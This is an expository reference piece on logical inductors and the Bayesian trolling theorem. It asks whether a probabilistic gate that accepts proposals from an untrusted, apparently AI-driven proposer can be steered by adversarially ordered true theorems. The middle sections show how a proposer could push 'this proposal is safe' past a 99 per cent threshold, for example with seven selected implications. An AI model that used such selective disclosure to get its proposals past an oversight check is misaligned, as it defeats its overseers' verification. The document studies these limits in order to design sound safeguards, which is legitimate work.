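# Logical inductors and adversarially chosen evidence: what non-exploitability guarantees

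## What is a logical inductor, and what does it mean to exploit one?

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat a probability as a price at which the reasoner must buy and sell bets. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no betting strategy of a certain kind can win unlimited amounts from it.

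The standard faces a hard test when somebody untrusted has a hand in choosing the reasoner's evidence. Picture a search process, powerful but not trusted, that turns out proposals: a rewrite of a program, say, or a plan of action. The strict way to handle them is to demand a proof with each one. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe this arrangement as a suggester-verifier architecture. An "intelligent but not fully trusted" component, the suggester, takes in an observation o and returns an action a together with a formal proof that

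EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, b),

where EU is expected utility and b is the action that a default policy, the fallback, would take after the same observation. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action a; otherwise it takes the fallback action, which may be to do nothing. So long as the theorems of the proof system are true, the agent does at least as well in expectation as its fallback, however devious the suggester.

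Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, builds software on the same pattern. A human, a language model or a search procedure proposes a change and submits evidence for it, and a small trusted gate admits the change only if the evidence passes its check. In Amin's demonstration, the gate of a self-modifying interpreter admits a new rule under which applying a number means multiplying by it, because a machine-checked proof shows that the rule only adds to what the interpreter could already do. The gate refuses a wrapper that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it.

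Requiring proof also rules out some good proposals, though, because only some safe policies are provably safe, as Soares (2014) points out in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*. Fallenstein and Soares found a case where more effort would not help. Suppose an agent is considering replacing itself with a near copy that checks proofs in the same theory, for instance ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The natural argument for the copy's safety requires ZFC to prove that whatever ZFC proves is true, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The agent therefore cannot use this argument to approve even an obviously harmless rewrite of itself. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a related limit in game theory, for programs that read each other's source code and cooperate only if they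 can prove that the other side will cooperate. Such a program either finds a proof within its allotted budget or does not, but an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence before the search ends.

Suppose that a reasoner that assigns probabilities replaces the verifier. It accepts a proposal if its probability for the sentence "this proposal is safe" exceeds a threshold, say 99 per cent. It still sees proofs, but they are proofs of other things (lemmas, special cases, the outputs of test runs), and the proposer has helped to select them. This setup is new to this report, but the worry behind it comes from earlier work on heuristic estimators, which are procedures that take a mathematical quantity and some heuristic arguments about it and return an estimate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out that the estimates can be systematically wrong if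 an adversary chooses the arguments. A reasoner who knows that somebody picked an argument to push the estimate as high as possible should also consider that the picker found nothing stronger, but an estimator that assumes nothing about selection can't do this. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) lists cherry-picked arguments, perhaps from a computationally bounded adversary, among the open challenges. The definition of a logical inductor doesn't model selection either, but it does include a guarantee about bets.

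### Uncertainty about a fixed fact

Nobody has the computing power to find the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, observes that one would still give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth, although the digit isn't random. This is called logical uncertainty. We already have programs that compute the digits of π and lack only the time to run them, whereas no amount of thinking will reveal how a coin landed out of sight, because that takes more information about the world.

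Ordinary probability theory does not allow such a state of mind. Its laws require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it too, and a reasoner that obeys the laws must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues make this argument with a much earlier digit and trace the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. One could apply the law only after somebody has proved the implication, but that leaves open what the probability should be before then.

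### Prices, deduction and plausible worlds

The theory divides time into days, n = 1, 2, 3, ..., which stand for successive stages of thinking. On each day the reasoner gives every sentence φ of a formal language a price Pₙ(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1 that a program must be able to compute. This is the price in dollars of a share that is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues call the whole sequence of prices a market and picture it as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, which the reasoner fills in as it learns more.

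What the reasoner can take as settled comes from a deductive process, a growing sequence of finite sets of sentences,

D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …,

in which Dₙ holds everything established by day n. The standard example takes Dₙ to be the theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. The definition does not require that order, or any other, so long as a program can produce the sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it "a rather barren notion of 'deduction'".

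A world is any assignment of true or false to all the sentences. The plausible worlds of day n, written PC(Dₙ), are those that obey propositional logic (the rules for "and", "or", "not" and the like) and make every sentence in Dₙ true. A plausible world may be mathematically impossible. Propositional logic treats "1 + 1 = 2" as a single unit, so the sentence is false in some plausible worlds until the deductive process settles it. New results can only remove worlds from the set. A deductive process is complete for a background theory Γ if in the end it removes every world inconsistent with Γ and no others. In symbols, PC(D∞) = PC(Γ), where D∞ is the union of all the Dₙ.

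### Traders and exploitation

A trader bets against the reasoner. On day n it places an order Tₙ, which names some sentences φ₁, …, φₖ and a number of shares ξ₁, …, ξₖ to buy of each; a negative number is a sale. Every purchase carries its cost with it, so the order has the form

Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Suppose that a trader buys 3 shares of φ at 40 cents and sells 2 shares of ψ at 30 cents. The order is written −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ, where −0.6 is the net 60 cents the trader paid. If φ is true and ψ is false, the position is worth 2.40 dollars. If φ is false and ψ is true, it is worth −2.60 dollars. Every order is worth zero at the day's prices, so a trader comes out ahead only if later deductions favor its side of the bet. The arithmetic here and in the examples below was done for this reference, since the 2016 paper leaves these figures to the reader.

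The trader's net worth after n days, as reckoned in a world W, is W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), where each share counts as one dollar if its sentence is true in W and as nothing if it is false. The trader exploits the prices, relative to the deductive process, if the set

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The set collects the trader's net worth on every day, in every world that is plausible on that day. A lower bound means that the trader never has more than some fixed sum at risk. Without an upper bound, its plausible winnings pass every figure that one cares to name.

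A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is a logical inductor over the given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. A trader is efficiently computable if some program, given the day number n, writes out the order Tₙ in time polynomial in n. The program writes the order as a formula with variables for the prices, which the market supplies.

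Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a reasoner who prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader who buys one share every day. After n days the trader has paid n/2 dollars for n shares. Suppose the deductive process first settles the sentence on day 100.

| Day | Worst plausible net worth (dollars) | Best plausible net worth (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | −25.00 | 25.00 |
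| 99 | −49.50 | 49.50 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 1,000 | 500.00 | 500.00 |

Through day 99, there are plausible worlds in which the shares are worthless and the trader has lost everything it paid. On day 100 the proof rules those worlds out, so the worst and best cases coincide, and the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on. If the proof arrives on day t, the trader's worst plausible loss is (t − 1)/2 dollars and its gains grow without bound, so it exploits the market.

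The definition requires a limit on the trader's possible losses, but that limit can be any finite amount. If the proof had arrived on day one million, the trader would have had as much as $499,999.50 at risk and would still have exploited the reasoner. If neither a proof nor a refutation ever arrived, the worst-case loss would grow by 50 cents a day without limit, so the same purchases would not count as exploitation. They also would not count if the reasoner eventually raised its price to a dollar and the trader stopped winning money. A logical inductor can therefore lose a good deal of money to a trader without violating the criterion.

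A trader can also exploit a market even if none of its shares ever pays out. Let φ and ψ be sentences such that Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars total. The portfolio is worth −5 dollars in a world where both sentences are false, 5 dollars where just one is true, and 15 dollars where both are true. Once "φ or ψ" enters the deductive process, worlds where both are false are no longer plausible, so the portfolio is worth at least 5 dollars in every remaining world. If the reasoner keeps its prices fixed and the trader repeats the order daily, the guaranteed worth of the trader's holdings rises by 5 dollars a day. The reasoner's mistake is that the two prices add up to only 50 cents, although at least one of the sentences must be true. A disclosed result can thus constrain the price of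 a claim it does not settle, which matters to a reasoner who may never see a proof of "this proposal is safe".

### Why traders must be continuous, and why they must be quick

The size of an order may depend on current and past prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price never causes a jump in the order. This restriction is needed because a sentence can refer to its own price. Suppose χ is true if and only if its price is less than 50 cents. Buyers profit at any price below 50 cents, because χ is then true, and sellers profit at 50 cents or more, because χ is then false. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price the reasoner could set. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must place no order at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price. LIA, Garrabrant and colleagues'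 algorithm for turning any deductive process into a logical inductor, depends on finding such prices against a combination of the efficiently computable traders.

The continuity restriction limits traders only slightly. Consider a trader that compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the price gap in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5. The holdings cancel in every plausible world, leaving a profit of 1 cent. As the gap closes, the order shrinks smoothly to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues compare continuity to seeing the prices with finite precision.

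The limit on traders' computing time makes the criterion achievable. A trader with unlimited time could calculate the digits of π, buy true claims about them while they cost ten cents, and wait for the deductive process to confirm them. To avoid exploitation by any such trader, the reasoner would need to know the answers in advance. Traders are instead restricted to polynomial time, which means that each one's running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Traders too therefore get more time to compute as the days pass. The exact limit is a matter of convenience, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) remark in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that it is "not crucial to the definition". A stricter limit would give a logical inductor that runs faster but detects fewer patterns.

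The same limit determines what a logical inductor must learn. If a fast program can spot a regularity among mathematical facts, a trader can bet on it, and the prices must come to reflect it or the trader's winnings will grow without bound. If no fast program can find a pattern, as may well be true of the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion. They also concede that their algorithm is "ultimately impractical" and that the bounds on how soon its good properties appear are poor.

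The criterion relaxes a much older standard, which forbids Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the reasoner's own prices but together lose money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued, in works published in 1931 and 1937, that rational probabilities must not allow one, and the argument supports the ordinary laws of probability. This demand is far too strong for mathematical claims because, as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookie can make a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Garrabrant and colleagues relax the demand by considering only bookies that are efficiently computable and forbidding only unlimited winnings at bounded risk. A reasoner can therefore take a single sure loss, which the old standard forbids, and still meet the new criterion.

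### What an untrusted proposer can do

In the mathematics the deductive process is simply given. Where a proposer supplies the results, it may have some or all of the following powers over what the reasoner learns and judges (the list is this reference's own):

- It can choose the order in which true results enter the deductive process, and so put the favorable ones first.
- It can react to prices. An adaptive proposer looks at what the reasoner believes today before it picks tomorrow's disclosure.
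- It can delay a result. In the "1 + 1 = 2" example the proposer would then control day t, and each further day of waiting would put another 50 cents of the trader's money at risk.
- It can omit a result for good. The deductive process may then never become complete, and worlds that the background theory excludes may stay plausible for ever.
- It can choose the claims that the reasoner has to judge, including the one on which acceptance depends.

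The proposer cannot pass off a false result as proved, because a trusted checker examines every proof before the result enters the deductive process, much as in the schemes of Fallenstein and Soares and of Amin. This is an assumption about the setting, since the definition of a deductive process allows any computable, growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, true or false. If a false sentence did get in, the plausible set would exclude every world that matched the facts, and a reasoner could satisfy the criterion while valuing its bets in worlds that don't match the facts.

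## How can true theorems shown in a chosen order mislead a reasoner?

A proposer that can show only true theorems can still strongly influence a reasoner that does not meet the logical induction criterion. The clearest case is a Bayesian reasoner, which starts from a prior that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic. When it sees a theorem, it applies Bayes' rule by discarding the cases in which the theorem is false and rescaling the rest to add up to one. Demski (2016), in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, proved that if a program can compute the prior, an adversary can "troll" the reasoner, pushing its beliefs up and down almost at will by choosing which theorems to show.

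### What one true implication does

Let x be the sentence in dispute, say "this proposal is safe", and let y be some other sentence. The reasoner sees no connection between them and gives each a probability of 1/2. There are then four equally likely cases: both true, only x true, only y true, and neither true. (The numbers in this example and in the table below are this reference's own.)

The proposer now shows a proof of "x implies y". The proof excludes only the case in which x is true and y is false. Three cases remain, each with probability 1/3, and x is true in one of them. So the probability of x drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and the probability of y rises to 2/3.

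The odds of x were 1 to 1 and are now 1 to 2. They halve again if the proposer proves that x implies another sentence to which the reasoner gives probability 1/2 given x. Ten such steps divide the odds by 1024. To raise the odds again, the proposer shows theorems of the form "not-x implies y". Each one rules out the case where x and y are both false, which doubles the odds of x.

| Theorems shown | Odds of x when pushed down | Probability of x when pushed down | Probability of x when pushed up |
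|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 7 | 1 to 128 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Seven theorems are enough to take "this proposal is safe" from even odds past an acceptance threshold of 99 per cent.

The proposer can mislead the reasoner with true theorems that need not have any bearing on x, by showing a weaker theorem and withholding a stronger one. If y is itself a theorem, then "x implies y" holds whether x is true or false. The reasoner does not know that y is a theorem, so it treats y as an uncertain consequence of x and lowers the probability of x. If the proposer had shown y instead, that probability would have stayed at 1/2. Showing y afterwards also returns it to 1/2 in this example, because two equally likely cases remain and x is true in one of them.

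Demski gives a real example of the same effect. The Banach–Tarski paradox is the theorem that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each as large as the original. It follows from the axiom of choice, a standard but once controversial axiom of set theory. Someone who learns this may come to doubt the axiom because it implies something that looked false.

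### Why the proposer never runs out of theorems

In the example, a suitable y happened to be available. The trolling theorem says that one always is. The simplest version, whose proof Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes three assumptions about the prior:

- A program can compute it.
- It obeys propositional logic, so that a sentence and its double negation, for instance, get the same probability.
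- It gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability of zero. Otherwise Bayes' rule would not tell the reasoner what to do when that theorem arrived.

A computable prior cannot meet the stronger demand of reflecting every consequence of the axioms, because no program can halt on every sentence and output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every sentence the axioms refute. So there are always consequences of x that the prior does not yet reflect.

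To halve the odds of x, the proposer needs a theorem y that the reasoner gives a probability of at most 1/2 assuming x is true, written P(y | x) ≤ 1/2. If there were no such theorem, every theorem would get more than 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would get less than 1/2, since its negation is a theorem. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing the prior and comparing these probabilities with 1/2. No program can do that, so the theorem the proposer needs must exist.

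Self-reference lies behind this impossibility, and one can also use it to write a suitable theorem down. (This explicit version was worked out for this reference.) By Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves, there is a sentence t equivalent to "the prior's probability for t, given x, is at most 1/2". It is a relative of the sentence χ from the previous section, which is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Suppose a program computes the prior exactly, as a fraction. Peano arithmetic can then settle t by following the program's steps:

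- If P(t | x) is at most 1/2, arithmetic proves t. The proposer takes y to be t.
- If P(t | x) is more than 1/2, arithmetic refutes t. The proposer takes y to be "not t", a theorem whose probability given x is less than 1/2.

The proposer then shows "x implies y", which is a theorem because y is one. Among the cases where x is true, only those where y is also true survive, and they have a total probability of P(x)·P(y | x). All the cases where x is false survive. Hence

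new odds of x = old odds of x × P(y | x) ≤ ½ × old odds of x.

The updated beliefs satisfy the same three assumptions, so the proposer can repeat the step indefinitely. The same argument with "not-x" in place of x shows that it can at least double the odds each time. In the explicit version, the proposer needs little more computing power than it takes to run the reasoner's program and write out the run as a proof.

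The proposer can mislead the reasoner even when the axioms refute x, by driving the probability of x as close to 1 as it wants before the refutation arrives. Demski also concludes that an adversarial order of proofs can make the reasoner arbitrarily wrong about claims that mathematics will later settle. For an acceptance rule, this matters more than what happens with undecidable sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute.

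### Swings without end

The main theorem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* concerns a slightly different reasoner, which updates on "t is provable" rather than on t. Demski had proposed this kind of updating so that a reasoner could take in new proofs in a way its earlier self would endorse. The reasoner's beliefs obey GLS, a logic of provability in which whatever is provable is true. The change narrows the class of sentences whose probabilities an adversary can manipulate, but the class remains large. If the reasoner is unsure whether the axioms refute x, the adversary can lower its probability for x arbitrarily far, and if the reasoner is unsure whether they prove x, the adversary can raise that probability.

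Some undecidable sentences meet both conditions forever. If none did, a program could again separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, this time by waiting for the reasoner to rule out one possibility or the other. The adversary can therefore insert extra theorems into any sequence of theorems the reasoner would have seen anyway. Each time it does, it pushes the probabilities of a longer list of vulnerable sentences closer to 0, and then closer to 1, than before. These probabilities never settle, because they keep returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

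The adversary adds theorems to the original sequence without removing any, so a rule that forced the proposer to eventually disclose every theorem would not stop the swings. In the example above, though, disclosing y undid a single step.

### Would it help to predict the proposer?

In a follow-up of May 2016, Demski showed that even a very simple adversary can defeat a reasoner that tries to protect itself by learning the proposer's habits. The idea behind this defence is that if the reasoner already expects tomorrow's theorem with near certainty, seeing it should hardly change its beliefs.

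Suppose the proposer goes through all the theorems of Peano arithmetic in a fixed order, y₁, y₂, y₃, ..., and each day proves "x implies yₙ", where x is an undecidable sentence, without looking at the reasoner's probabilities. Each proof multiplies the reasoner's odds of x by pₙ, the probability the reasoner then gives yₙ assuming x. If the reasoner predicts well, pₙ is close to 1. But the long-run odds of x depend on the whole product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × ..., which equals the probability, given x, that all the theorems are true.

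For a computable prior that probability is zero. Demski argues that otherwise the prior would have some chance of picking out a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which no computable prior can have. The details linking this to the earlier argument are this reference's own and apply to a reasoner that updates on theorems directly. Suppose the product settled at some r above zero. Once the partial product fell below 2r, the reasoner would think it more likely than not, given x, that all the remaining theorems are true. Every theorem would then have a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2, so a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. The product must therefore shrink to zero, and the odds of x shrink with it.

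A made-up case shows how this can happen even as the predictions improve. Suppose the reasoner gives the nth theorem a probability of n/(n + 1), so that it expects the first with probability 1/2, the second with 2/3 and the third with 3/4. The product of the first n probabilities is 1/(n + 1). After 1,023 theorems, the reasoner predicts each new one with 99.9 per cent confidence, but the odds of x have fallen to 1/1024 of their starting value, as they did after ten surprises. The improving predictions slowed the fall, since the proposer needed about a hundred times as many theorems, but did not prevent it.

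The reasoner may have far more computing power than the proposer, whose list of theorems may follow a quick and regular procedure. Demski concludes that the designer of such a reasoner must accept a prior that is uncomputable, is incoherent, or stops short of full confidence in patterns that keep holding. The one harmless case is when the reasoner has already proved the theorem it is shown, because it then has nothing to update on. This helps only if the reasoner chose its own order of search. If it proved the theorem early by guessing what the proposer would show next, the proposer still steered its search.

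Demski's deeper worry was that a bad order could mislead a reasoner in the same way even without an outside adversary, because a reasoner that runs its own theorem prover also sees theorems in some order.

### Why not allow for the selection?

A familiar reply is that a reasoner should consider how the evidence was chosen. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may make only true statements but may leave things out, and points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The standard Bayesian advice is to update on the speaker's choice to mention the stamp, and to ask how likely the speaker was to mention it if the box were empty. Somebody at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski discussed the trolling theorem, made the same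 point about balls drawn from a pit. What you learn from the colors depends on whether the person showing you the balls picked them at random.

The advice works in the four-case example. Suppose the reasoner knows that the proposer says "x implies y" whenever it has a proof of y, whether or not x is true. When the reasoner hears the implication, it infers that y is true and keeps its probability for x at 1/2.

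The trouble is that a computable reasoner cannot follow the advice in general. Demski made this argument in March 2020 in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*. A listener hears a series of statements from a speaker and keeps "X" separate from "the speaker claims X". Demski's claim is that no Bayesian listener can have all four of these properties:

- The listener's beliefs are computable.
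- The listener considers the speaker honest, so that its probability for X, given that the speaker claims X, is 1.
- The listener avoids blatant contradiction: its probabilities for X and for "not X" never add up to more than 1.
- The listener has an open mind about what the speaker will say. For any list of statements that a program could generate, it gives some probability to the speaker reciting that list.

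The proof again uses a probability of 1/2 to separate theorems from refutable sentences. An open-minded listener gives some probability to the possibility that the speaker is reciting all the theorems of Peano arithmetic. If the speaker does recite theorems, the listener can become more than 50 per cent confident that the recital will eventually include every theorem. From then on, the listener expects each theorem to come up with probability above 1/2. Because it considers the speaker honest, it must also give the theorem itself a probability above 1/2, and each refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. A program that computed the listener's beliefs could therefore separate theorems from refutable sentences. No program can do that, so no program can compute the listener's beliefs.

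The speaker in this proof is simple and not devious. The listener may even have a perfect model of it among its hypotheses and easily predict every word. But the listener cannot work out today everything that follows from the speaker's being honest in all that it will ever say.

The result does not rule out approximate defences. A commenter on Demski's post described a listener that relies on the speaker's correctness only for questions that the speaker has already answered or will answer within the next 1,000 steps. This listener is not a standard Bayesian, because its hypothesis deliberately covers only some questions. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023) gives an everyday example, which the post lacked. Two camps of news sources each report a filtered version of the same events, and the reader does not know how reliable any source is. A reader persuaded by either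 camp will find most of that camp's sources believable and most of the other's not, so the reader has to judge the facts and the filters together.

### A prior that cannot be trolled

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, January 2018) presents a way around the trolling theorem, using a prior devised by Sam Eisenstat that obeys Bayes' rule and still limits what an adversary can do. Sentences are drawn one after another from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive chance of being drawn, and any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic is rejected. Eisenstat treats this sequence as the order in which someone announces truths to the reasoner. When a theorem arrives, the reasoner updates on "this was the next sentence announced", whereas the trollable reasoner would update only on "this sentence is true".

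The probability of x never falls below μ(x) while x remains undecided, because the next sentence drawn might be x itself, however many implications against x the proposer has shown. Likewise, it never rises above 1 − μ(not x). The probabilities also converge. For any sentence x, there is a finite set of other sentences so large that the process will almost certainly settle x before it draws anything undecided from outside the set. Once the proposer has revealed all the logical relations within that set that it ever will, further theorems barely change the probability of x. The final probabilities therefore depend only on which theorems the proposer eventually shows, not on their order.

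Eisenstat's reasoner achieves this by always expecting the next announcement to come from the same distribution μ, whatever has come before. A proposer could show it a thousand theorems that all count against x, and it would still not treat the selection as biased. In terms of the 2020 argument, it does not have an open mind about what the speaker will say.

A commenter on an illustrated version of the result found a further weakness. The chances that μ assigns must add up to 1, so for any fixed ε > 0, only finitely many sentences can have a chance greater than ε. For all the others, the limits allow swings from ε to 1 − ε. Convergence means that these swings must eventually stop, but it gives no bound on when. The commenter also noted that mathematics has many infinite families of sentences that seem essentially alike, so protecting only a few of them looks arbitrary.

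The objection is especially serious for an acceptance rule with a threshold of 99 per cent (the calculation is this reference's own). The upper limit keeps an undecided claim from crossing the threshold only if μ gives its negation a chance of at least 1 per cent, and at most 100 sentences can have a chance that large. For those few claims, the limit also blocks honest proposals, because the reasoner can accept such a proposal only after the disclosed theorems settle the claim. This brings back the requirement of proof that probabilities were meant to relax.

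Demski had by then begun to doubt that a reasoner should always follow Bayes' rule. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), Demski argues that a reasoner can trust its future self's judgment without being able to predict how that self will respond to each proof, because the response may involve more computation than the reasoner can foresee. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski reports that no computable prior is guaranteed to converge when the observations are rich enough, and adds that the theorem has "a lot of caveats". Updating on the order of announcements, as Eisenstat's reasoner does, is one way to avoid the problem, but Demski suspects that every such fix will be either uncomputable or "really dumb". Logical inductors don't have to follow Bayes' rule, and their prices settle because a trader could otherwise profit forever by buying low and selling high.

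## Does the guarantee hold whatever order the proposer chooses?

The proposer chooses which results enter the deductive process, and the reasoner's prices respond, but the proposer never bets against the reasoner. The logical induction criterion limits only what traders can win, so it protects the reasoner indirectly. If an efficiently computable trader could recognise how the proposer's manipulation affects prices, and could bet against it at bounded risk, that trader's winnings would grow without limit. A logical inductor allows no such trader, so the manipulation must either stop or shrink until nobody can profit from it. This holds even if nobody actually places the bets, because the criterion covers every efficient betting program, including any that suit this particular proposer.

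### Why prices cannot swing forever

The convergence theorem for logical inductors states that the price of every sentence φ approaches a limit, P∞(φ). Garrabrant and colleagues prove it by contradiction. If the price had no limit, it would fall below p − ε infinitely often and rise above p + ε infinitely often, for some level p and some margin ε > 0. A trader could then buy at the low prices and sell at the high ones.

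Suppose, for example, that the price keeps moving between 30 and 70 cents. The trader buys one share at 30 cents and sells it at 70, making 40 cents whether or not φ is true. After a thousand swings it has 400 dollars in cash, and it never had more than 30 cents at risk.

The actual proof has to take care of two details. A trader that bought ten shares in one trough, a hundred in the next and a thousand in the one after would profit from every swing, but it would also risk more each time, so its losses would have no lower bound. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share. It must also trade continuously, so it starts to buy when the price falls below p − ε/2 and completes its purchase only at p − ε, and it sells in the same gradual way on the other side. Every fraction of a share that it buys costs at least ε/2 less than p, and every fraction that it sells brings in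 at least ε/2 more than p. Hence

cash after n days ≥ −p + (ε/2) × (number of shares traded so far).

If the swings never end, the number of shares traded and the trader's cash both grow without limit. The trader's remaining holding is never worth less than zero, so its net worth grows without limit in every world.

The trader only has to react to the swings, not predict them. It also doesn't have to discover the right values of p and ε, because there is a separate trader for every pair of rational values and the criterion must hold against all of them.

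The proof doesn't depend on why the price moved, because the trader uses only the price of φ and ignores the deductive process. The price may have risen because of a theorem proposed in good faith, because the reasoner thought for longer, or because a proposer picked a theorem to push it up. The trader needs no model of whoever picks the theorems, unlike a Bayesian who tries to allow for selection. Against the adversary in the trolling theorem, this trader would make nearly a dollar per swing.

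The theorem does not specify the limit of the price. The proof also gives no reason to expect two different orderings of the same theorems to lead to the same limit, although they do with Eisenstat's prior. The proposer may therefore still influence the final price of a claim that the axioms leave open.

The proposer cannot push that price all the way to 0 or 1, however. Suppose the simple adversary from the previous section, which drove a Bayesian's odds of an undecidable x toward zero, did the same to a logical inductor. A trader could buy one share of x when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend less than a dollar in total, while its number of shares grew without limit. The proposer can never truthfully refute x, so there is always a plausible world in which x is true and every share is worth a dollar. The trader would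 therefore exploit the inductor, which the criterion forbids. A similar argument with sales keeps the price from approaching 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. How far the limit stays from 0 and 1 depends on the complexity of the sentence, and the theorem does not prevent an undecidable claim from settling above an acceptance threshold of 99 per cent.

### What a complete deductive process adds

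A price can settle in the wrong place. The theorem on limit coherence rules this out for claims that the background theory Γ decides, and it makes the limiting prices of all other claims fit together. It states that these prices form an ordinary probability distribution over the worlds consistent with Γ. By a result that Gaifman published in 1964, it is enough to check three conditions:

- If Γ proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
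- If Γ refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

Each condition has its own trader. For a theorem whose price settles below a dollar, the trader is the one from the "1 + 1 = 2" example, except that it starts buying only once the price is near its limit and the deductive process has established the theorem. For a refuted sentence, the trader sells instead of buying.

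The third condition works by arbitrage. Suppose φ costs 30 cents and ψ costs 40, but "φ or ψ" costs only 60 (figures invented for this report). A trader sells a share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents and buys a share of "φ or ψ" for 60. Once the deductive process has ruled out that both are true, the shares cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day.

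All these traders have to wait until the deductive process has established the relevant fact, which a complete process eventually does. The proof works however late this happens, because for every date there is a trader with that date written into its program. So a proposer that eventually discloses everything, in whatever order, cannot keep the price of a refuted claim away from zero, but it may still raise that price before the refutation arrives.

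If the proposer never reveals a theorem, its price need not approach a dollar. The same proof, applied only to the revealed results, still shows that the limiting prices are coherent with those results (this variation on the proof is this report's own). Prices converge whether or not the proposer eventually reveals every theorem.

### How LIA resists every trader at once

A proposer cannot arrange its disclosures so that no reasoner meets the criterion, because LIA meets it under any arrangement. These theorems would otherwise be of little use. LIA has three parts, which Garrabrant and colleagues call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

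MarketMaker sets the day's prices against a single trader. It receives the trader's order as a formula, so it can work out how the order would change with the prices. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, describes its task as finding the trader's "fair prices", at which the trader mostly has no reason to bet. To find them, imagine raising the price of each sentence the trader wants to buy and lowering the price of each sentence it wants to sell, in proportion to the size of the order. A price V(φ) then becomes

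max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ))),

where T(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader orders at the prices V. The maximum and minimum keep the result between zero and one dollar.

Because the order changes continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that some prices are unchanged by this adjustment. At those prices, the trader either places no order for a sentence, buys it at one dollar, or sells it at zero. The trader cannot profit in any world, since a share is always worth between zero and one dollar.

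Two orders, both this reference's own examples, show both outcomes. A trader that orders 0.5 − V(φ) shares buys below 50 cents and sells above it. The adjustment leaves only the price of 50 cents unchanged, where the trader orders nothing. A trader that orders 2 − V(φ) shares orders at least one share at any price. The only price the adjustment leaves unchanged is then one dollar, where the trader buys one share that can never gain in value.

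Brouwer's theorem does not say how to find the fixed point, which may involve irrational numbers, whereas the reasoner's prices must be rational. MarketMaker therefore tries one list of rational prices after another until it finds one at which the order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. It can check this because the order names finitely many sentences, so only finitely many combinations of truth values matter. Over all the days together, the trader gains less than

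1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

This limit applies in every world, plausible or not, and MarketMaker never uses the deductive process. As Fletcher notes, the resulting prices are safe against that trader relative to any deductive process. A proposer therefore cannot weaken this part of the algorithm through its choice of disclosures.

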